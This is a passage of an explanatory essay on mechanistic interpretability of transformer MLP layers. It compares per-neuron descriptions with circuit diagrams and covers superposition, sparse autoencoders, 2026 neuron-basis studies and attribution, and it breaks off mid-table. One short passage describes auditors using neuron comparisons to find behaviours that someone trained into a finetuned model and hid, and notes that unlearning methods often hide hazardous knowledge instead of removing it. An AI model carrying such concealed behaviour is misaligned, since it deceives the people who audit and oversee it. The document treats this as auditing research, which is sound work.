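# Parts lists and circuit diagrams: describing how the neurons of a transformer layer work together

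## What an MLP layer computes, and two ways to describe it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still commonly study, has twelve blocks, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

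Anyone can download GPT-2 Small, but a person can't tell what one of its layers does by reading the layer's several million weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that works on this problem. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled binary.

The description recovered from an MLP layer can take two forms. A parts list records what each neuron individually responds to or adds to the output. A circuit diagram describes the layer's functional organisation, meaning how the neurons' contributions depend on one another and combine into an operation. The layer's arithmetic shows why someone could have a parts list but still lack a circuit diagram.

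### The residual stream and the MLP formula

At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and layers change it only by adding vectors that they compute from its current value. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a block as two such steps, first adding the attention layer's output and then the MLP layer's. After the last block, a matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

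Before a layer reads the stream, the model normalises it. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

With x standing for the normalised vector, the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out·act(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

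For each neuron, the matrix W_in has one row of 768 weights and the matrix W_out has one column of 768 weights. The two b terms are biases, constant offsets that some later model families leave out. The layer applies act, a simple nonlinear function, to each of the 3,072 numbers separately.

The formula is easier to interpret neuron by neuron. Write rᵢ for neuron i's row of input weights, bᵢ for its bias and wᵢ for its column of output weights. Its activation is

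aᵢ = act(rᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of output vectors:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂ + b_out

A neuron measures how far x points along one fixed direction, passes the result through the curve, and uses the output to scale a fixed vector wᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. The input therefore affects only how much of wᵢ the neuron adds. In GPT-2 Small, each neuron has 1,537 parameters (768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias), each MLP layer has about 4.7 million, and the twelve MLP layers together have nearly half of the model's 124 million.

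Many sets of directions span the layer's 3,072-dimensional space equally well, but Ferrando and colleagues explain why the neurons, which are its coordinate axes, are natural candidates for meaningful units. Without act, the layer would be the product of two matrices, and one could rotate the space between them and undo the rotation in the second matrix without changing any output. No direction would then be special. Because act works on each coordinate separately, a rotation does change the output, and this sets the coordinate axes apart from other directions. Single neurons may still not be meaningful units, because under the superposition hypothesis a network packs more features into a layer than it has neurons, and single neurons then respond to mixtures of features.

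### Activation functions

The original transformer used the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived it from a unit that randomly multiplies its input x by one or zero. The unit multiplies by one with probability Φ(x), the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The GELU is the average result, x·Φ(x). Much like ReLU, it leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and makes large negative ones almost zero.

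In between, the curve dips below zero. Its lowest point is about −0.17, at an input near −0.75, and it climbs back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A similar curve, Swish, x·σ(x) with σ the logistic function, dips somewhat lower.

| Input | −3 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.170 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| Swish | −0.142 | −0.241 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

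The dip is small, but it can affect counts of how often neurons "fire". A GELU neuron in the dip adds a little of its output vector with the sign reversed. A researcher who counts a neuron as firing when its activation exceeds 0.1 leaves out the dip, while one who applies that threshold to the absolute value also counts the neuron as firing for every input between roughly −1.5 and −0.25.

Most current models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix with two and multiplied their results together, neuron by neuron. In the version known as SwiGLU, with the biases left out, the activation of a neuron with gate weights gᵢ and input weights rᵢ is

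aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ·x) × (rᵢ·x)

and W_out acts on the activations as before. To pay for the third matrix Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that every variant had the same number of parameters. After full pre-training the ReLU layer scored 1.677 in log-perplexity (lower is better), the GELU layer 1.679 and the SwiGLU layer 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted the design, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts, while *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for its success as poorly understood.

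A gated neuron still has one activation and one fixed output vector, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines neurons in gated layers this way. But its activation now depends on two input directions and can be large and positive or large and negative. If the gate direction gives 3 and the other gives −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the other gives 2 instead, the neuron adds the same vector with the opposite sign. A description such as "this neuron fires on dates" is therefore less informative for a SwiGLU model than for GPT-2, because it doesn't specify the sign of the activation.

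### Ablation and perplexity

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it. They run the model until it has computed the part's activation, replace that value, and let the run continue. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is not always neutral. A neuron whose activation is near 0.8 on most text supplies a nearly constant offset, and zeroing it removes that offset along with any information carried by its variations. Some experiments therefore use the neuron's average activation instead.

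The usual yardstick for the damage is perplexity. Take the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms of these probabilities, reverse the sign and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, the same as for a model that guesses evenly among four options each time. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) measured a perplexity of 32.3 for GPT-2 Small on half a million tokens of Wikipedia text. Setting the output of the last MLP layer to zero raised the perplexity to 37.7, an increase of about 17 percent. Zeroing only neuron 2123 in that layer changed it by less than 0.1 percent.

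The second kind of result is ambiguous. The neuron may do nothing important, or other neurons may contribute nearly the same thing, so that removing it has little visible effect. Ablating one neuron at a time does not distinguish these cases, and overlap is likely in a layer where 3,072 neurons all add into the same 768 numbers.

### Neurons with no wires between them

The MLP layer computes all 3,072 activations in parallel from the same x, without using any neuron's activation to compute another's. Any coordination between neurons in the layer is therefore indirect.

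Neurons in the same layer don't send signals to each other, but they are related through their shared input. Two neurons whose input weights point in similar directions tend to fire on the same tokens, while two whose input weights point in opposite directions tend to fire on different tokens. The layer also sums the neurons' output vectors, so vectors that point the same way reinforce each other and opposed ones cancel.

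Normalisation provides a less obvious route, through which a neuron can reduce the effect of everything written in a direction it doesn't write to. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and holds (2, 0). RMSNorm turns the first coordinate into 1.41. If a neuron then adds 6 to the second coordinate, the stream holds (2, 6), and RMSNorm turns the first coordinate into 0.45 instead.

Later layers can also combine what earlier neurons wrote. Suppose two neurons each add either 0 or 1 along a direction that a ReLU neuron in the next block reads with a bias of −1.5. The later neuron fires only when both earlier ones did, so the three form an AND gate, even though the earlier layer only adds its neurons' outputs. The outputs of a model's last MLP layer can't be combined this way, because only a final normalisation, the conversion to scores and the softmax come after it.

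The neurons within a single MLP layer are not connected to one another, so a circuit diagram of the layer is a claim that certain neurons together do something one would not learn by studying them individually. There is some direct evidence that joint effects in real layers differ from the sum of individual ones. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, which presents the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small as a routing program, zeroed three groups of neurons in that layer. Zeroing each group separately changed perplexity by +0.2, +1.3 and −0.3 percent, for a sum of +1.2 percent. Zeroing all three groups at once, twenty neurons in total, raised perplexity by 2.1 percent.

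### Two neurons, two operations

The smallest example has two neurons and a single number x as input. Neuron A computes ReLU(x) and neuron B computes ReLU(−x). A fires when x is positive and B fires when x is negative, each in proportion to the size of x, which fully describes what they respond to. The same pair can appear in two different layers, one where both neurons have an output weight of +1 and another where A has +1 and B has −1.

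| | x = 3 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, ReLU(x) | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron B, ReLU(−x) | 0 | 3 |
| Output with weights (+1, +1) | 3 | 3 |
| Output with weights (+1, −1) | 3 | −3 |
| Output of either layer with B ablated | 3 | 0 |

The layer with weights (+1, +1) computes |x|, which discards the sign of the input. The layer with weights (+1, −1) returns x unchanged, so it is linear even though both its neurons are nonlinear. The neurons have the same response descriptions and firing statistics in both layers, including that A and B never fire together. Ablating B also changes both outputs by the same amount (3 at x = −3), but in opposite directions.

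The example also works with GELU, which lacks ReLU's sharp corner. The difference GELU(x) − GELU(−x) equals x·(Φ(x) + Φ(−x)), which is exactly x because the two probabilities add up to one. The sum GELU(x) + GELU(−x) is a smooth approximation of the absolute value, equal to about 2.99 at both 3 and −3.

The example illustrates three kinds of claim that descriptions of neurons often conflate. The first concerns a neuron's input side, or what makes it fire ("B fires on negative numbers"). Researchers usually support such a claim by running a lot of text through the model and looking at the tokens on which the activation is high. The second concerns a neuron's output vector, or what it writes ("B pushes the output down"). Researchers can test this from the weights alone, for instance by computing which tokens' scores the vector would raise, as long as they set aside what later layers do with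 it. The third concerns how neurons combine ("A and B together compute the absolute value"), and only evidence about several neurons at once can support it. The routing account of GPT-2 Small includes all three kinds of claim, and Balogh offers its pseudocode as a picture of the layer's functional organisation, not as a literal causal program.

If a parts list says exactly when each neuron fires and what it writes, anyone can work out the layer's output from it, as in the two-neuron case. The MLP formula is itself such a list, with 3,072 entries, but it is also what people could not understand to begin with. Verbal descriptions that people can follow are approximate, and their errors may be large compared with the sum of the neurons' contributions. Suppose one group of neurons contributes 100 along some direction and another contributes −99, so the layer's net output there is 1. If the descriptions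 of each group are accurate only to within ten percent, the net output they imply could be anywhere from about −19 to 21. How much a parts list reveals about the whole layer therefore depends on how much the neurons' contributions cancel, which can be found only by adding them up.

### Airplanes and radios

Biologists had a version of this argument before transformers existed. Kitano (2002), in *Systems Biology*, compared identifying all the genes and proteins of an organism to listing the parts of an airplane. The list is useful but does not explain how the airplane flies. Kitano also argued that a diagram of the interconnections would not be enough, because it resembles a "static roadmap", whereas biologists want to know the traffic patterns, why they emerge and how to control them. Kitano judged that methods that group genes by whether they are active together reveal correlations but do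 not establish causes.

In the same year, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) how his colleagues would repair a broken transistor radio. In his thought experiment, they buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what stops the music. One laboratory finds that a long metal object is indispensable. Another finds that some radios play well without it but need a graphite object instead, and the two argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Eventually they have catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. Lazebnik grants that this catalogue is sometimes enough to fix the radio, as when a part has visibly burnt out. It fails when several adjustable components are out of tune with one another, because no single part is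 broken. An engineer's diagram would help, since it uses standard symbols, records the values that matter, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, and omits the colours.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording later ran the removal experiment on a chip that runs video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest mattered to only one game, so a naive reading would identify a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that one game happens to use at a given point and another does not.

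Biologists have to discover the connections in a cell, whereas a transformer's connections are already given by its weights. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells the radio story and credits the engineer with understanding once the components have been traced and the circuit drawn. By that standard, every MLP layer of GPT-2 Small would already count as understood. Kitano's standard is more useful here because it requires working out which contributions add up, which cancel, and on which inputs, none of which the weights show directly.

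## The view that describing single neurons comes first

To learn which neurons reinforce or cancel each other, researchers have to study pairs, and the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 4,717,056 pairs, too many to study carefully. But if only 240 of the layer's 3,072 neurons mattered on a given token, 28,680 pairs would remain, and if each of the 240 had a short, reliable description, a researcher could guess which pairs were worth an experiment. This is the strongest argument for writing the parts list first. It assumes that few neurons matter at once, that each keeps the same role across texts, and that a short description of the role predicts what the neuron will do. Where all three assumptions hold, researchers can leave the layer's organisation until later, because they will discover it through ordinary experiments.

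Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, contrasts two ways of working. One is to study how the network's own neurons relate and have AI agents run large numbers of experiments on them. The other is to assume that a list of features is hidden in the network and train a second model to extract it. The field began with neurons and turned to extracted features when neurons seemed too tangled to describe. This changed the choice of component but not the order of work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-term agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team as decomposing networks into interpretable components and then describing how these interact.

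### Poor scores, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate writing the parts list, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of a GPT-2 neuron and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage, and the description's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata recalls that, by the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable.

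A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly, that it predicted badly from a good description, or that the passages were unrepresentative. It can also mean that the neuron has no short description, which is what most researchers concluded. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) provided further evidence for this conclusion. A person rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

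The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose a layer has to record three features using two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To check for a feature, a later unit measures how far the recorded point lies along that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so no information is lost. If two features are present, their readings drop to 0.5, so the scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. But each of the two numbers varies with more than one feature, so inspecting either number alone reveals only a mixture. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the idea on a small network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons.

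If real layers are like this, the particular mixture in a neuron tells a researcher almost nothing, because the network could have packed its features in many other ways that were nearly as good. One would have to unpack them first. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that takes a layer's activations a and computes

f = ReLU(W_e·a + b_e)

â = W_d·f + b_d

The vector f has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the weights to make

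‖a − â‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises active entries, so that only a few are above zero on any one token. Each entry of f is then a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction in activation space. With this method, as Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* reports, the team turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, among them one for DNA sequences and one for legal language.

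The finer list describes a sometimes poor approximation of the layer. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting a state-of-the-art sparse autoencoder into a model's residual stream usually degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of such features would require inserting autoencoders at several layers, which might degrade the predictions further, so the circuit diagram would describe a noticeably worse model than the original.

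Work on neurons continued in the meantime. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An explainer model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the descriptions, which matched a human expert's on automated metrics. This made it possible to produce a complete parts list with relatively little compute. But matching an expert does not show that the descriptions are good, because an expert's description of a neuron with no clear interpretation would also be poor.

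### One main job per pole

Cammarata argues that neurons could be described all along. The essay counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately, as a "pole", because a SwiGLU neuron may do a different job with each sign. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

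These percentages depend on where the auditor draws the line. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so whether it responds to one thing or several depends on whether weak firings count. The auditing tools can also mislead. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide. He thinks the more important question is why different things share a neuron.

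The essay attributes such mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the mixture was arbitrary. Superposition and recursive generalization predict different training histories. If a network packs features wherever they don't interfere, there should be no path from one to the next, whereas if neurons grow by recursive generalization, a researcher who follows one through training should see each new feature appear next to an earlier one. Cammarata reports seeing such growth in every case examined. The training record is important because, with enough intermediate steps, a person can connect almost any two things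 after the fact.

Much of the older evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, and Cammarata helped establish that evidence. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team returned to the most famous example, a neuron that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied it by generating images that maximised its activation. Because the training set contains so many cats and dogs, those images included whiskers and fur that were not needed to activate the neuron. The team kept its generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what makes the neuron's activation most negative. V-shaped outlines, including fox faces, jets of flame and the spray of a fireboat, activate the neuron, and round shapes suppress it.

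Cammarata also takes back the example that introduced superposition to the field, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature there, some later neuron would have to read that combination back out, and none does. When InceptionV1 is trained with architectural improvements from after 2014, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. The first studies had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer.

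Superposition should be worst when a layer has too few neurons, so Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, the ten neurons were still interpretable, only broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for separate angles. This counts against superposition in that layer, but the layer is an easy case. Curves at neighbouring angles have an obvious common description and appear in most photographs, whereas superposition is supposed to occur among features that seldom appear together. A language model has to distinguish thousands of names and facts that don't lie on a continuum as angles do.

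Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also gives an argument from first principles for expecting readable neurons in language models. Linsefors accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts it for neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, 36,864 neurons write into the same 768 numbers. In Linsefors's view, superposition in both places would produce too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. Both camps would then be partly right, since the neurons would be legible but the vector they write to would not.

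### Sparsity, subcircuits and modes

Goodfire followed the essay in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team, which includes Cammarata, described three ways neurons might have failed as units. Neurons might rarely play identifiable roles, so that only clusters or directions were meaningful. They might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when they fire.

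The sparsity test measures how many neurons matter. On each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so if a model's loss is 2, a 2.9 percent rise increases its perplexity by about 6 percent. Balogh removed the entire last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which raised that model's loss by 4.4 percent. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but 2.9 percent is clearly not negligible. The test does show that most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, which Tigges and colleagues place above the 97th percentile on the positive side and below the 3rd on the negative side.

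To address the second worry, Tigges and colleagues changed what counts as one role, because deciding whether Colorado and tornadoes are "the same concept" is partly a matter of taste. For each firing of a neuron, they trace the subcircuit around it, meaning the neurons in earlier layers that drove the activation and the neurons in later layers that used the output. They then cluster a neuron's subcircuits into modes. Two firings belong to the same mode if similar neurons drive them and similar neurons use their output, regardless of whether the passages share a subject. They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one with a much larger causal effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but find the number of modes small enough to describe.

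This method departs from a strict parts list because a neuron's entry also records its relations to neurons in other layers, and so describes some of the organisation. It does not record relations between neurons in the same layer. Two such neurons can have well-described modes and share several of the later neurons that use them, but one would still need to compare their output vectors to find out whether they reinforce or oppose each other at those later neurons.

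Research agents, which are language models that can run experiments, then wrote a description of each neuron studied, and the team tested these in several ways:

- *Detection.* A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The team ablated the neuron, substituted activations predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the substitutes recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored.
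- *Input synthesis.* From the descriptions, the agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is a lenient test. The description "American states" would probably be enough to distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones, though it would wrongly predict that the neuron activates on Utah. Simulation is much stricter, since it requires a value for each token and checks whether the rest of the model can function with those values. Input synthesis rules out the possibility that a description fits only the passages the agents derived it from. None of the three tests would reveal a rare mode that the agents never came across.

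### Reading neurons by what they write

Later the same month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defended neurons as units of analysis by examining their outputs, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They addressed three old objections: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their main tool is the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

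Elie describes the computation in *J-space, open models*. One nudges the residual stream at a given layer, records how the final layer changes in response, and averages over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J that represents the layer's typical effect on the final layer. For a neuron with output vector w, J·w estimates what w has become by the final layer, and multiplying the result by the matrix that produces the token scores shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Since J is an average, this estimate can be wrong in contexts where later layers do something unusual with the vector. This hardly matters for the last MLP layer, because almost nothing comes after it.

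One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the approach. It fires for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", although its automated description, of the kind that Choi and colleagues produced, does not mention the name. Its activation is negative in both cases, because its gate is open only when the other factor is negative. The neuron therefore adds −w to the stream, where w is its output vector, and someone who read w itself would get the sign wrong.

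Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The finding is limited to simultaneous contributions. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a claim about what it writes is much easier to support than a claim about what makes it fire. The result is still informative, because a single vector could promote "John" and "bicycle" together, as one would expect under superposition, and apparently it seldom does. But the result doesn't establish what makes a neuron fire, and nobody could predict from the entry "adds John" that a question about password cracking would activate this one.

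They moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether layers share a common set of directions, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own coordinates, a vector that meant "John" in one layer would mean something else, or nothing, in another. The finding supports the parts-first view more than the 1 percent figure does, because descriptions of neurons in different layers can use one vocabulary, and a researcher can add up contributions from several layers to the same concept without translating between them.

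The result on facts fits that view less well. Switching off one or two neurons rarely makes a model get a fact wrong, and it usually takes changes to many. Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. An auditor can recognise these concepts but can't tell from them alone how the neurons are organised, whether they contribute independently to one total or substitute for each other.

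In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether the list is useful as it stands. They treated a neuron as a steering vector (a direction added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour) with a built-in condition for when to apply. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most strongly and their J-lens readings. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. Because a finetuned model keeps its predecessor's neurons, the researchers could also compare the two models neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained in and hidden.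 Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

None of these uses needs a circuit diagram, which may be the strongest practical argument for the parts list. The parts list also fits the direction of the field. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has turned from full decomposition towards research that can help safety work within about eighteen months. But a tool can find the right neurons in a finetuned model even if no one can explain how those neurons work together.

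### How few neurons are few enough

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, this share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons kept still rose in every family.

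| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 MLP layers and the largest 62. For a diagram of one layer, the relevant number is the count per layer, which rises about sixfold, from about 780 neurons to about 4,600. An entire MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has fewer neurons than that. A large count does not make any single neuron harder to describe, so the finding does not contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study. But the large count weakens the hope that the important neurons on a given token would be few enough to study together.

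Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent also depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead, 12 percent is enough to stay within the same loss. The neurons are sparse in both cases, though less so than Goodfire's figure suggests.

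Another worry is that the expert neurons may look more selective than their weights make them. If the router sends an expert only tokens from computer code, its neurons' strongest activations will fall on code whatever their weights are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from grouping the tokens. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the objection may not apply to Goodfire's results.

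A related problem is that descriptions may not hold on other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a description is valuable if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks how Goodfire's results would hold up on gibberish, on jailbreak prompts, or on random sequences whose pattern a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Shone and Dunlap say that one reason researchers gave up on neurons is that explanations change with the dataset. Input synthesis partly addresses this, since it takes neurons beyond anything in the corpus, but it pushes them in the direction their descriptions already name, and strange text might push them in directions that nobody has named.

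### Joint effects that a list of neurons leaves out

Even if all of these objections fail and somebody produces a list in which every entry is short, accurate and valid on any text, the descriptions would still need to be tested together. Goodfire's simulation test replaces a neuron's activations with predictions and measures the recovery neuron by neuron. It doesn't measure the recovery when every neuron in a layer is replaced at once. Many of the errors will cancel in the sum if they are unrelated, but they will add up if the descriptions all miss the same thing, such as the weak firings that everyone agreed to ignore.

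Effects on the later network don't have to be additive either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors in which each vector steered a model well towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and a model's own output vectors may have more predictable effects. But if Shone and Dunlap are right that a neuron works like a steering vector, Hewitt's result shows that accurate entries for two neurons may not be enough to predict what the pair does.

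Reading the connections off the weights doesn't solve this either. The natural measure of how strongly neuron i drives neuron j in a later layer is rⱼ·wᵢ, the dot product of neuron j's input weights and neuron i's output vector. These vectors share only 768 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±0.036, so almost every pair of neurons appears to have some connection. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because they too must pass through the narrow residual stream. Large weights can connect two components that are never active on the same text.

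That leaves experiments on groups of neurons, which proponents of the parts-first view always intended to do. But the groups are hard to choose. The roughly 4,600 neurons that matter on one token in one layer of the largest Gemma 3 model form more than ten million pairs and sixteen billion triples, and good descriptions can only suggest which to try. Another approach is to start from a particular output and work back to the neurons that produced it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with gradients in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, having found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

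## The view that circuits should be traced output by output

Starting from one output removes the need to guess which groups of neurons to test. Suppose a model has continued "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The gap between the two verbs' scores is a single number, and each neuron raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged. Two neurons that both raised it worked together on this output, even if their descriptions look unrelated, and two that moved it in opposite directions worked against each other. Until someone chooses an output, there may be no answer to whether two neurons cooperate. Their output vectors can both raise the score of "have" relative to "has" while one raises "cat" relative to "dog" and the other lowers it. Researchers who trace circuits therefore pick an output first and then look for organisation in whatever produced it.

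### Attribution

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to ablate it. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately takes 458,752 runs of the model for a single prompt. Attribution estimates all the effects together. Let m be the number to explain, such as the gap between two scores, and let a be a neuron's activation. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes it for every neuron in one backward pass through the network. If m kept changing at that rate while a fell to zero, m would drop by

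a × ∂m/∂a

This is a first-order estimate, which replaces a curve with its tangent. To compare a prompt with a contrasting one, such as "The secretary near the cars", researchers replace a with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the curve bends. Suppose m is the sum of the activations, capped at 1.

| | One neuron, a = 3 | Two neurons, a = b = 1 |
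|---|---|---|
| Fall in m after ablating one neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.9 | 0 each |
| Frozen multiplier | 1 | 0.5 each |

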